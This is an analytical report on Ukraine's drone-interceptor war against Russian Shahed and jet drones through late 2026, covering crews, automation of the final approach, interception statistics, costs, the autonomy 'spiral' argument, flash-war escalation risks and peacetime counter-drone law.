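Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) describes two kinds of interceptor. Multicopters take off vertically, and the fastest reach 350 to 400 km/h. A crew can launch one within a minute of putting it on the pad, and several dozen in a short time. Fixed-wing interceptors take off from a catapult, and each launch takes about 15 minutes to prepare. They fly at only 160 to 180 km/h but can stay up for over an hour. Crews mostly use multicopters against Shaheds and fixed-wing interceptors against slow, high-altitude reconnaissance drones.

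A crew has three or four people. The pilot flies the interceptor, the navigator follows the target on radar and directs the pilot, a technician prepares the drone and an engineer fits the warhead. They take up position before Russian drones enter Ukrainian airspace and may wait a long time. In ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026), one pilot said his crew arrived at eleven in the evening and left at five the next day, in temperatures down to −11°C.

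An interception begins when radar detects a Shahed, often tens of kilometres away, and software shows it as a moving dot on the crew's screen. Microphones and observers help detect drones that fly too low for radar. A situation centre combines data from dozens of radars and assigns each target to a crew or weapon. Once the dot appears, the crew has only a few minutes before the Shahed moves out of range, according to Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026).

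The pilot launches and climbs towards the dot. Radar tracks the interceptor too, so the navigator can see both drones and guide the pilot towards a meeting point. The pilot then has to find the Shahed through the interceptor's camera, and many flights fail at this stage. Borys, who commands the crew that Reuters visited, recalled a night when they launched ten times without finding a Shahed. On another night, fog made them give up.

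After a person or a machine spots the Shahed, the pilot can chase it by hand or let software lock on, which means the software picks out the target in the camera image and follows it from frame to frame. Terminal guidance then steers the interceptor according to where the target appears in the image.

The time an interceptor takes to reach a target it has detected depends on the direction of approach. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) gives a maximum detection range of 800 metres for the software of one new model, the P1-SUN Long. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h takes 29 seconds to close that distance if it approaches a Shahed flying at 200 km/h from behind, and less than six seconds if they meet head-on.

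The interceptor rams the Shahed or explodes beside it, and some models explode only when the pilot gives the command. Crews try to make the Shahed's own warhead explode in the air, because a drone knocked off course can fall anywhere and explode on the ground. Radar then shows whether the target has gone. Euromaidan Press watched a bunker crew destroy a reconnaissance drone and then wait minutes for that confirmation.

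If the pilot misses, a multicopter may not have enough battery for a second attempt, and landing it with explosives on board is dangerous. A fixed-wing interceptor can often try again or return to base. One unit flew the same polystyrene aircraft 50 times without finding a target, and it landed safely each time.

### How much of the flight software does

Three arrangements are in use, and they differ mostly in when the pilot lets go of the controls.

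| Step | Pilot flies throughout | Automatic final approach | The "95%" system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | Crew, from the radar picture | Crew, from the radar picture | Operator, on a screen |
| Launch and fly to the area | Pilot, with the navigator's directions | Pilot, with the navigator's directions | Software, after the operator's order |
| Find the target on camera | Pilot | Pilot and software | Software |
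| Final approach | Pilot | Software, after the pilot's order | Software |

The P1-SUN, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, can fly with or without automatic targeting. DroneXL (2026) retells a New York Times report of a demonstration against a replica Shahed. The software marked the replica with a green square long before the pilot could have spotted it. The pilot set the drone to follow it, released the controls, then pressed a button to order the strike.

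SkyFall trained this software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. The pilot could presumably see the target in most of them, so the software may have had little training on fog. Zvook's sound classifiers performed worse on recordings from new places, and a camera classifier could similarly perform worse in new weather or on a new type of drone.

An interceptor can steer itself to its target without an expensive computer. Zoria (2026) reports in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* that an upgraded interceptor called Zirka brought down a jet-powered drone. Its software finds the target, tracks it and steers, so the crew mainly manages the closing speed.

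By June 2026, SkyFall had counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions. Human pilots were therefore overwhelmingly responsible for the success of Ukraine's interceptors up to then, and that success provides little evidence of how well automation performs.

### What "95%" measures

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Next-generation interceptors* that a company in Brave1, the government's programme for defence start-ups, has automated 95% of the interception cycle, from launching the drone to destroying a Shahed. An operator watches the targets on a screen, selects one and gives the order to engage. The software then flies the interceptor to the area, recognises the Shahed and attacks it. UNITED24 Media reports that the operator can cancel at any moment.

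MaXon Systems, a Kyiv start-up, developed an autonomous system for intercepting Shahed drones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones*. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) reports that the company's fixed-wing interceptor costs about $3,500, flies at up to 300 km/h, reaches targets 30 km away and can navigate without GPS. A Dutch partner supplies the terminal guidance. A Ukrainian special-purpose unit tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region, and DroneXL dates its first confirmed interceptions to 8 June 2026.

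The 95% is a share of the work, not a hit rate. The ministry has not explained how it calculated the figure, which could be a share of time, steps or the pilot's workload. If it measured time, the remaining 5% of a five-minute flight would be 15 seconds, which is enough to choose a target and press two buttons. The cycle starts at launch, so the figure excludes setting up the radar, arming the interceptor and establishing that the track is hostile.

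Two other claims also use the 95% figure, but neither is a result for MaXon's system. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, set a target of stopping 95% of Russia's long-range attack drones with all weapons combined. The headline of Litnarovych's article, *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones Tear Through Russian Shahed Swarms With 95% Kill Rate*, refers to pilots' success.

The ministry's announcement about that system does not include its failure rate, the number of flights, kills or cancelled attacks, or how often the software locked on to the wrong object. The test therefore showed that the system can destroy a Shahed in combat, but not how reliably or in what weather.

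A human operator still authorises the engagement, but does so by approving a dot on a radar picture. The software later selects the object in the interceptor's camera view that it matches to that dot, and it could select the wrong one if several interceptors and Shaheds are close together. *Interceptor Training and Employment* (Bower and Martire, 2026) calls identifying friendly forces a difficult problem wherever the areas that crews defend overlap.

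Cancelling an interception is also harder than the length of the flight suggests. At full speed, the interceptor takes six minutes to fly 30 km, which leaves plenty of time to call it off if another unit reports that the track is friendly. But the camera can reveal a mistake only near the end of the flight. The supervisor in the earlier example, who needs 18 seconds to intervene, would then have 11 seconds to spare in a chase from behind and none in a head-on approach. The supervisor also needs a working radio link to cancel.

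SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. A drone that took off by itself but waited for a person's permission to strike could save a minute or more. If it also struck without permission, it would become an operator-supervised weapon, though its construction would need little change.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Interceptors first destroyed Shaheds in early 2025. The earliest model became ineffective after four months, when Russia raised the Shahed's speed from 170 to over 200 km/h, fast enough to outrun it. Ukraine still made 100,000 interceptors that year, according to its National Security and Defense Council.

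Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko of the Air Force said in February that interceptors accounted for 30% of all destroyed Russian drones (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Over Kyiv, they accounted for more than 70% of Shahed downings that month, according to Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief. In April, Cherevashenko told Reuters that the national share had reached 40%.

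Interceptors' share of kills can rise without the defence as a whole improving, and news reports sometimes confuse the two. For example, Ukrinform ran the headline *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, but Fedorov had said that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptors had doubled. The overall interception rate could not have doubled, because it was already above 80%. It rose from 83% to 91% by June, according to a speech by Fedorov reported in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* (Petrov, 2026).

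Official announcements seldom include the number of flights. The exception is the February 2026 count used earlier, which recorded about 6,300 flights and roughly one kill for every four. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Started 2026 with Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production* (2026) reports President Zelenskyy's figure of a 68% success rate. If his figure covers only flights that found a target, about a third of the February flights found one, which is consistent with what Borys's crew told Reuters.

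Some interceptors return after a failed flight, so the cost per kill calculated earlier from four flights is an upper estimate, at least for the drones themselves. The number of flights needed per kill may also differ between reconnaissance drones and Shaheds, which the February total combines.

Ukrainian sources cited in *A war of drones* say flights rose by nearly 55% in March, which would mean about 9,800 flights that month. The same article reports that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. That total is hard to reconcile with Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026), in which a ministry adviser says the P1-SUN alone downed over 3,000 Shaheds that year. At least four other interceptor models were in wide use, so the two totals probably cover different periods or sets of targets.

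For later months, the official figures describe the targets in detail but not the weapons that hit them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists these drones:

| Type | Destroyed in October 2026, by all weapons |
|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Shaheds and decoys | 4,455 |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | 2,688 |
| Reconnaissance drones | 1,104 |
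| Lancets, small attack drones | 809 |

Manufacturers supply some of the missing data, though they have a commercial interest in it. In Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026), General Cherry says its Bullet interceptor destroyed 1,200 Shaheds in the month to late November. The company put the Bullet's share among anti-Shahed interceptors at 36.75% for November, up from 14.65% in September. If that is a share of kills, all interceptors together destroyed roughly 3,300 Shaheds in a month, or about 60% of the drones that Owl Insight counted as stopped in November. This estimate would not hold if the figure is a share of purchases.

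As with the launch totals, independent analysts mostly work from official counts, which Reuters said it could not verify. Units also have a reason to claim every kill they can, because downing drones earns them points they can spend on more equipment. The government probably knows much more than it publishes. Fedorov said that after every large attack, the Air Force and the units involved examine each drone's route and why some got through.

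### Production and prices

Ukraine makes interceptors faster than its crews use them. The defence ministry reported deliveries of more than 1,500 a day in December 2025 and January 2026. At that rate, units would have received 42,000 in February, nearly seven times the number of flights that month. Training flights, breakages and stockpiles account for some of the difference. In March, the head of a Ukrainian arms-industry association said production was two to three times what the forces needed. SkyFall says it alone could make 50,000 a month.

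Most interceptors on Brave1's online market cost the equivalent of $1,140 to $2,275, but officials usually quote $3,000 to $5,000. Reported prices differ even for one model, the P1-SUN, which DroneXL puts at about $1,000 and Euromaidan Press at about $3,000. The prices may not cover the same parts, since a drone can come with or without a night camera, a targeting computer or a warhead.

A crew also needs more than the drone. The Serhii Prytula foundation, a Ukrainian charity, raised about $3.5 million for fixed-wing interceptors and the equipment to operate them, and says the interceptors have brought down more than 830 reconnaissance drones. That is about $4,200 per drone brought down, not counting the soldiers' pay or the radar.

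### Why automate a flight that takes minutes

Cherevashenko has called staffing the biggest challenge, ahead of production. Bower and Martire, two American soldiers who took the P1-SUN course, explain why it is hard to solve quickly. The course began with a test of flying over obstacles, and students had two attempts and no warm-up. Nearly half the class failed, although most had just finished a three-week course on another drone. Those who passed spent five days learning to launch, navigate, manage the radio link and arm the drone, and some of them failed at the end.

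About 1,000 crews were working by April, according to Reuters. If the number was similar in February, each crew flew on average about once every four or five nights. So pilots were scarce where Shaheds arrived, while many elsewhere had none to intercept. Some of the best pilots now fly over the internet and switch between launch sites in different regions, though ground staff still have to prepare the drones at each site. One pilot reportedly shot down two Shaheds from 500 km away.

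Software could also let one person run several interceptors at once. Suppose ten Shaheds cross a crew's area in ten minutes, each interceptor flight takes five minutes, and a quarter of flights destroy their target. A pilot flying one interceptor at a time can make two flights and destroy an average of 0.5 Shaheds. An operator running five automatic interceptors at a time can make ten flights and destroy an average of 2.5. If approving each flight takes five seconds, the operator spends only 50 seconds of the ten minutes on approvals.

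The time saved here comes from automating the flying, so removing the operator's approval as well would save almost no additional time. Automation also helps a tired, cold pilot searching a dark screen at night, because software doesn't lose concentration.

Automation may not help in bad weather. Fedorov said Ukraine was developing automatic guidance for such conditions, but an ordinary camera gives software no clearer view through fog than it gives a pilot. Serhii "Varshava", who commands an interceptor company in the Nemesis brigade, thinks weather may hold automation back. His brigade shot down 276 Shaheds in January, more than any other unit. He told Ukrainska Pravda that before automation, Ukraine should have enough crews to cover most of the routes into the country and an interceptor that works in any weather, even if a person flies it.

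### Speed, radar, radio and cost

Jet-powered drones have reduced the advantage that interceptors gained in the spring. To catch a target from behind, an interceptor has to fly faster than it does:

time to catch up = distance behind ÷ (interceptor speed − target speed)

An interceptor flying at 300 km/h takes 108 seconds to catch a Shahed that is 3 km ahead and flying at 200 km/h. It cannot catch a jet drone flying at 400 km/h from behind. An interceptor flying at 425 km/h would need more than seven minutes to close the same 3 km gap with the jet drone, probably longer than its battery lasts at that speed. The crew can instead try to meet the drone head-on, but then has only a few seconds to see it and steer.

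Faster interceptors exist. *1020th Regiment Interceptor Drone Destroyed Geran-5 at a Speed of 425 km/h* (Safronov, 2026) reports a kill in September, and General Cherry has developed a version of its Bullet interceptor with an afterburner. SkyFall told Janes that its JetKiller strikes jet drones once they slow down to save fuel. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that designing fast enough interceptors was possible but mass-producing them cheaply was much harder.

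Aircraft still shoot down many of the jet drones. On 6 December 2026, Mykhailo Drapatyi, the current commander-in-chief, said that Ukraine was stopping at least 80% of them and that F-16 fighters accounted for 40% of those downed (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The rate was about 55% in September. The 80% figure may describe the better nights, since the Air Force reported stopping 73 of 105 jet drones, or about 70%, on 4 to 5 December. Drapatyi put the rate against propeller-driven Shaheds at 95 to 100%, depending on the weather.

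Gaps in radar coverage limit every kind of interceptor, including automatic ones. Shaheds that once flew above 500 metres now sometimes fly at 100 metres, where trees and hills hide them, and Varshava says a drone can be almost overhead without appearing on radar. Near the front, units often have to move their radars to protect them, and radars with overlapping coverage interfere with each other. When radar misses a drone, a crew can sometimes still hear it, but an automatic interceptor that needs a radar track to reach the right place has no substitute.

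Limited battery life means crews must set up close to the Shaheds' routes. Even fixed-wing interceptors can fly for no more than an hour and a half, too short for constant patrols, so a crew in the wrong place usually cannot help. Freezing weather shortens battery life further.

Radio channels can also run out. Bower and Martire found that only about six to eight interceptors could fly in one area before their signals seriously interfered with each other. Two operators with five automatic drones each would exceed that limit. Software that didn't need continuous video from the drone could ease the congestion, but the operator would then see less of what the drone was about to hit.

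In April, they called push-button interception in general economically and operationally unrealistic because it required advanced radars, expensive cameras and computers, and unreliable AI models. MaXon's combat test two months later weakens the operational objection, while the economic one depends on the hit rate. A $1,000 interceptor that succeeds on a quarter of its flights and is lost on the rest costs $4,000 per kill. A $3,500 interceptor would have to succeed 88% of the time to match that. It could still be worth buying at a lower hit rate if it freed pilots or stopped more Shaheds, since a Shahed that gets through may do far more damage than either interceptor costs.

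### Buyers and copies abroad

The missile shortages of the war with Iran quickly created a foreign market for Ukraine's interceptor drones. By 11 March, the United States and its allies were asking Ukraine for help (Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*). Ukraine offered interceptors without AI, and DroneXL reports that this helped Zelenskyy secure agreements with Gulf states. Ukraine has since changed its law to let companies sell their surplus abroad.

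European governments have mainly paid for production or started their own. Germany has funded thousands of Ukrainian interceptors. Britain planned to make 2,000 a month for Ukraine under a joint project called Octopus. The German company Tytan says Ukrainian forces already use its interceptor in combat (Rozouvan, *Tytan Interceptor UAV being used in combat by Ukraine, says manufacturer*).

Some of the foreign designs cost much more. Militarnyi's *Interceptor for “Less Than $50 Thousand”* describes the Interceptor-MR from the company MARSS, which rams its target at 288 km/h and carries no explosives. It receives target position updates in flight, then switches to an infrared camera for an automatic final approach. If the operator cancels the attack, it flies back to base. At close to $50,000, it would cost as much as 14 of MaXon's interceptors, so its owner would need to recover it often.

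A buyer also needs people who can use the drones. Bower and Martire write that the United States had no course like the one they took in Ukraine. They also write that interceptors will not give an army a working defence without navigators, antennas, warning networks and places to practise. They recommend training crews on simple, piloted systems first and adding automatic guidance later.

Several Ukrainian companies offer equipment that lets pilots in Kyiv fly interceptors at a distant site. A Gulf state could in principle hire experienced pilots for a night instead of spending months training its own. It would then have to decide whether those pilots may strike over its cities on their own authority or need one of its officers to approve each attack.

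## How attackers and automated defences change each other

A country that copies Ukraine's interceptors gets a defence designed for the drones Russia flew in early 2026, and Russia has changed its drones since then. The two sides have been adapting to each other for four years. Some observers think autonomy on each side forces the other to automate further, until people have little left to decide. The Ukrainian record is long enough to test this claim, although officials have published interception rates for only some of the adaptations.

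### From preset routes to steered drones

Russia began launching Shahed drones at Ukraine in September 2022. Its factories were slow to replace the cruise missiles it had fired, and RUSI describes the drones as a cheap way to keep up the attacks. The first drones followed routes that Russian crews had entered before launch. Some flew low to avoid radar, and others flew high enough to force Ukraine to use expensive missiles instead of its mobile gun teams.

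Jamming made many Russian drones drift off course. In late 2024, Ukraine's Air Force listed a large share of each night's drones as lost from tracking rather than shot down. Russia added antennas that resist jamming and launched more drones, reaching about 1,000 a week by March 2025. Many of these were decoys, which work without sophisticated software.

Russia then gave some drones cameras and radio modems so that an operator in Russia could steer them in flight. The modems form a mesh network, in which each drone can pass on signals for the others, so a message can take another path if one is blocked. This made the drones less autonomous, since they had previously flown by themselves. RUSI reports that Russia also added armour, rear-facing cameras for avoiding interceptors, and air-to-air missiles that had little effect.

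Other Russian drones became more autonomous. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a small attack drone with a computer that can pick out targets in its camera image. Ukrainian officials also reported finding similar computers in some recovered Shaheds. Nobody has published how many Russian drones recognise targets this way, or whether they hit more often than drones that don't.

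Ukraine's interceptor drones made the older Shaheds much less effective. According to RUSI, interceptors could bring down 150 drones from a salvo of 800 by September 2025. By June 2026, Ukraine's combined defences were stopping 91% of Russia's long-range drones.

### Jet-powered drones in 2026

That success did not last. *A war of drones* shows the gap between launches and interceptions widening from June, as Russia turned to jet-powered drones. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* reports that Russia launched about 800 of these drones in four days in late August, most aimed at Kyiv.

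The table combines several official and press counts. Officials did not give launch totals for September and October, so the totals for those months are calculated from the numbers or rates they published.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | about 350 | 50 to 60% | 140 to 175 |
| July | 1,500 | 50 to 60% | 600 to 750 |
| August | about 2,800 | about 60% | about 1,100 |
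| September | about 3,500 | about 55% | about 1,600 |
| October | about 3,900 | 66% | about 1,300 |
| November, nights only | 2,809 | 73% | 747 |
| 22 to 28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 255 |

The rates for June and July come from an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, published in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 2, 2026* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) gives 1,935 jet drones stopped that month. The 55% rate comes from Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026), which was published on 27 September, so it may not hold for the whole month. The November rows draw on Owl Insight and h.ua.

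Ukraine stopped a larger share of drones in October than in August, but Russia launched so many more that the number not stopped probably rose. Even at the pace of the last full week of November, about 1,100 a month would get past the defence, as many as in August, though some of these would crash or miss.

The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that a third of the jet drones evaded interception that month. Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds of all kinds, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859. It stopped 89% of the propeller-driven ones. If it had stopped the same share of the jets, about 700 Shaheds would have got through instead of 1,600. More than half of the Shaheds that got through therefore did so because jets are harder to stop than propeller drones. Speed is the obvious reason, but jets also tend to fly higher,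 and Ukraine had spent two years preparing for the slower type.

The official counts for October differ. The Air Force's daily reports add up to 6,158 launches and an 84% interception rate, compared with 75% in the General Staff's figures. ISW could not explain the difference. The Air Force includes decoys, which might raise its rate, but including them should also have raised its launch total, which is lower than the General Staff's. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists 7,143 Shaheds and decoys destroyed that month, more than either launch total. The gap between jets and propeller drones is too large for these discrepancies to explain, but a change of a few points from one month to the next may not be real.

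There are also two explanations for the fall in Russia's total launches over the summer. *A war of drones* treats it as a sign that Ukraine's interceptors had gained the advantage. ISW thinks that jets did so much damage per launch that Russia could send fewer drones and stockpile the rest for winter. The return to more than 6,000 launches in October fits ISW's explanation better, although both could be partly right.

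### Ukraine's answers in the autumn

At the start of October, many Ukrainian crews had no weapon that could reach a jet drone. Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* describes a machine-gun team near Kyiv that watched jet drones cross its sector one after another, too high and too fast for its guns. Ukraine was using jamming and AI to steer incoming drones into narrow corridors where interceptors could wait for them, but most interceptors were still too slow for the jets. Manufacturers said that building enough new interceptors and training the pilots could take up to six months.

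F-16s could catch the jet-powered drones, but Ukraine had few F-16s and many were awaiting repairs. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine also had to fire scarce Patriot missiles at drones. The Ministry of Defence says Russia sent small groups of jet-powered drones to different regions. This would make it harder for a few fighters to cover all of those regions.

Faster interceptors began to shoot down Geran-5 drones. Two Ukrainian companies were already testing jet-powered interceptors in June, according to *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* (Rozouvan, 2026). *1020th Brigade's Jet Drone Shoots Down Geran-5 at 430 km/h* (Safronov, 2026) describes a jet-powered interceptor destroying a Geran-5 in October. *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that an upgraded Zirka destroyed another at an altitude of 3,500 metres.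 These are single successes that developers or units chose to announce.

The share of jet drones stopped rose from about 55% in late September to 77% in late November, well before the manufacturers' six months were up. ISW suggests that jet-powered interceptors may explain part of the improvement. Fighters probably explain more of it, since Ukraine's commander-in-chief credits F-16s with 40% of the jet drones downed. No official has published which weapons shot down the rest. Results varied a lot between raids. The Air Force had already reported stopping 84% of the jet drones in one attack at the end of September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026).

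Automatic gun turrets contributed much less. In early November, the Ministry of Defence said private air-defence crews had used them to destroy more than 60 targets. The military may have had other turrets, but 60 is under 1% of the drones the ministry counted as destroyed in October alone.

Ukraine has also jammed the Shaheds' radio links. Presidential adviser Serhii Flash says teams took a few weeks to build a jamming network with equipment at hundreds of places in Kyiv (Safronov, 2026, *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*). He says the network forced Russia to pause, upgrade its Shaheds and look for other technical solutions, but he gives no figures for how many drones it stopped.

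Russia has also kept adapting. In November, ISW said that a silent final approach might let jet drones get past some of Ukraine's acoustic sensors (Vivdych, 2026, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*). Ukraine intercepted 143 Banderols, small jet-powered cruise missiles, in October, up from 86 in September. Zoria reports that President Zelenskyy cited Russian internal documents showing plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and other one-way attack drones in 2027. UNN's *Украина перехватывает до 99% российских ударных дронов, но враг готовит новую угрозу* (2026) says that Russia plans to make up to 3,000 jet drones a month. If Russia launched all of them, Ukraine would have to stop 88% to limit the number that got through to 350, the number Russia launched in all of June.

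### Does autonomy force autonomy?

The spiral claim holds only if one side gains from making its weapons more autonomous and the other responds by automating its own. This table lists the main steps and what drove each.

| Step | Period | Main driver | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drones on preset routes | From September 2022 | Price and height | No comparable rate |
| Jamming, then resistant antennas | Mostly 2023 to 2025 | Electronic warfare | Official totals mix jammed drones with those shot down |
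| Decoys and mass launches | Mostly 2024 to 2025 | Numbers and price | About 1,000 launches a week by March 2025 |
| Radio-steered drones, then jamming of their links | 2025 to 2026 | Human control in flight | A Russian pause, but no rate |
| Onboard image recognition | From 2025 | Autonomy | None published |
| Interceptor drones | From 2025 | Price | 91% of all drones stopped by June 2026 |
| Jet drones in large numbers | From June 2026 | Speed and height | 50 to 60% of jets stopped in summer |
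| Fighters and faster interceptors | Autumn 2026 | Speed | 77% of jets stopped in late November |

Autonomy was the main cause of only one of these eight steps, and no published figure shows that it changed the results. The largest measured changes came from cheap interceptors, most of them piloted by people, and from jet-powered attackers, whose main advantage was that they could outrun those interceptors.

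Ukraine stopped only 26 of the ballistic and hypersonic missiles fired at it from September to November, or 8%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The Patriot system has had an automatic mode for decades, but Ukraine was short of interceptors for it to fire.

The timing of the jet drones also weakens the idea that each side simply reacts to the other. RUSI argues that the drones came from years of industrial planning. Analysts at the Centre for Defence Reforms, a Ukrainian research centre, predicted them in early 2025, when interceptor drones had barely begun to work, but nobody acted on the warning. Russia therefore can't have developed the jet drones only because the interceptors succeeded, though the interceptors' success in spring 2026 may have persuaded it to use jet drones in large numbers.

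Attackers and defenders are both using more autonomy, for reasons that have little to do with the other side's autonomy. Jamming gives attackers a reason to use drones that can find targets without a link to an operator. Defenders automate the final approach because pilots are scarce and fast targets leave them only seconds to steer. The Zirka's operator still has to confirm the target before the software starts tracking it.

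Restraint by one side may not lead to restraint by the other. If Russia gave up image recognition, Ukraine would still want automatic guidance, because Russia's jets would be just as fast and Ukraine would have just as few pilots.

Fights between drones still depend heavily on pilots. In Militarnyi's *Vampire Bomber Drone Fends Off Attack by Four Russian Interceptor Drones* (2026), the manufacturer SkyFall says the Russian drones attacked from several sides, some from the direction of the sun, a fighter tactic more than a century old, to blind the bomber's camera. The bomber's pilots dodged the attackers, and its propellers destroyed them.

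### When there is no link to jam

The best case for a spiral between attackers and defences is indirect and begins with jamming. The effect of jamming depends on how a drone navigates.

| Type of drone | Jamming satellite navigation | Jamming the radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Preset route | Can send it off course | No link to jam |
| Steered by an operator | The operator may be able to correct the course | Cuts off the operator, though the drone may continue on a preset route |
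| Finds its way and its target by camera | Little effect | No link to jam |

A defender has to physically destroy drones of the last type or let them through. Suppose that 100 drones attack and jamming diverts 30 of them. If interceptor drones destroy one target for every four flights, the defence needs about 280 flights to destroy the other 70. If the attacking drones no longer need satellites or a link, jamming diverts none of them and the defence needs about 400 flights. At ten flights per crew each night, the extra 120 flights would take 12 more crews. Ukraine is short of pilots, so automating the flights might be its easiest way to add them.

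In this chain, the attacker's autonomy leads to the defender's, but the evidence for this is thin. Ukraine installed jammers at hundreds of places in Kyiv in late 2026, which suggests that most Russian drones still needed a communication link. But the jamming has given Russia a stronger reason to build drones that work without one.

If defenders could no longer use jamming, identification errors would also do more harm. Jamming may make a friendly drone drift away or return to base, while an interceptor destroys it. If the track turns out to be a light aircraft, jamming leaves the pilot a chance to keep flying by sight. But jamming is also dangerous, as the stray drones in Lithuania and the Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny suggest.

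### Escalation between automated systems

Some researchers worry more broadly that automated weapons on two sides could react to each other and start or widen a war before anyone can intervene. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at CNAS, popularised the term "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, made a similar argument in the journal *Survival* in 2017. They pointed out that neither side could test in advance how its systems would interact with the enemy's, because each keeps its software secret.

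The usual analogy is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A large automated sell order set off rapid selling among trading programs, and the Dow Jones index briefly fell about 9% below the previous day's close. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. War has no referee who can pause both sides, as Scharre notes, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards.

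Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. He correctly judged the alarm to be false. An automatic system that followed the sensor data would have passed on the warning as real.

Two automated systems can escalate like the trading programs only if each responds to what the other does. Suppose two navies in a crisis both let their ships fire automatically at anything that fires on them, and each response takes 20 seconds. If a false track causes the first shot, a headquarters that needs 68 seconds to check with another unit, as in the earlier supervision example, would get its answer after three more shots.

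When a turret shoots down a Geran over Ukraine, no Russian weapon automatically fires back. Russian commanders plan the next raid over hours or days, which gives people on both sides time to make decisions. A feedback loop is more likely where automated weapons can also attack the launchers, radars or ships that fire at them.

No flash war is publicly known to have happened, although automatic defences have been in service since around 1980. In 2003 an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar. The incident resembled how a flash war could begin, but the pilot, rather than an automatic system, decided to fire, and the exchange ended there.

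Most of the other evidence comes from games. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the game, the United States and its allies faced China, and both sides had many autonomous systems, whose speed led to unintended escalation. This was a single game, and its players were imagining how future weapons would behave.

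Supporters of automatic interception reply that shooting down an uncrewed object is far less provocative than losing a city or a crew. Some evidence supports this. *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, describes wargames in which participants retaliated less when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

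A successful interception can also remove the pressure to retaliate. Supporters of Iron Dome have long argued that it saves Israeli lives and so gives the government time to choose a response. Critics say it also makes long exchanges of fire easier to tolerate. Lin-Greenberg found a similar trade-off with drones. People were more willing to risk drones than to risk pilots, so drones may cause more incidents even if each is less likely to escalate.

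The defenders' argument holds only if the target is actually uncrewed. A defence that mistook a neutral or hostile power's aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did with allied jets in 2003, could kill the crew during a crisis. The argument also covers only the interception itself. If an automatic weapon destroys a drone and then fires at the place it came from, it may hit the people who launched the drone.

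## Engaging drones over cities, airports and borders in peacetime

In peacetime, a drone's operator is much more likely to be a hobbyist, a photographer or a smuggler than an enemy soldier. The United States has more than 1.7 million registered drones, according to the Associated Press report *‘Our heads are exploding’* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). The wartime case for firing at machine speed assumes that an attacker will certainly do harm if nobody fires. Most drones over an American or European city will do no harm, so a mistaken shot causes damage without preventing any. Most peacetime alarms are also false, as in the earlier classifier example.

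### Debris, airliners and the law

Wreckage from a drone that has been shot down can hit people on the ground, and the risk rises with the density of the crowd below. The following illustrative figures assume that a small drone's wreckage endangers anyone within an area of one square metre. In a district with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, a tenth of them outdoors, the chance of hitting somebody is about one in 2,000. Shooting down 100 such drones raises the risk to about 5%. Over a stadium crowd with two people per square metre, even one falling drone will almost certainly hit someone. These estimates exclude the danger from explosives and stray bullets.

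Airliners also keep flying in peacetime, so a country would have to close an airport each time it wanted the protection Ukraine gets from its closed airspace.

American law generally treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a federal crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that police may also break wiretapping law by intercepting a drone's radio signals, and computer-crime law by taking control of it. Congress has therefore had to exempt particular agencies from these laws before they could act against drones.

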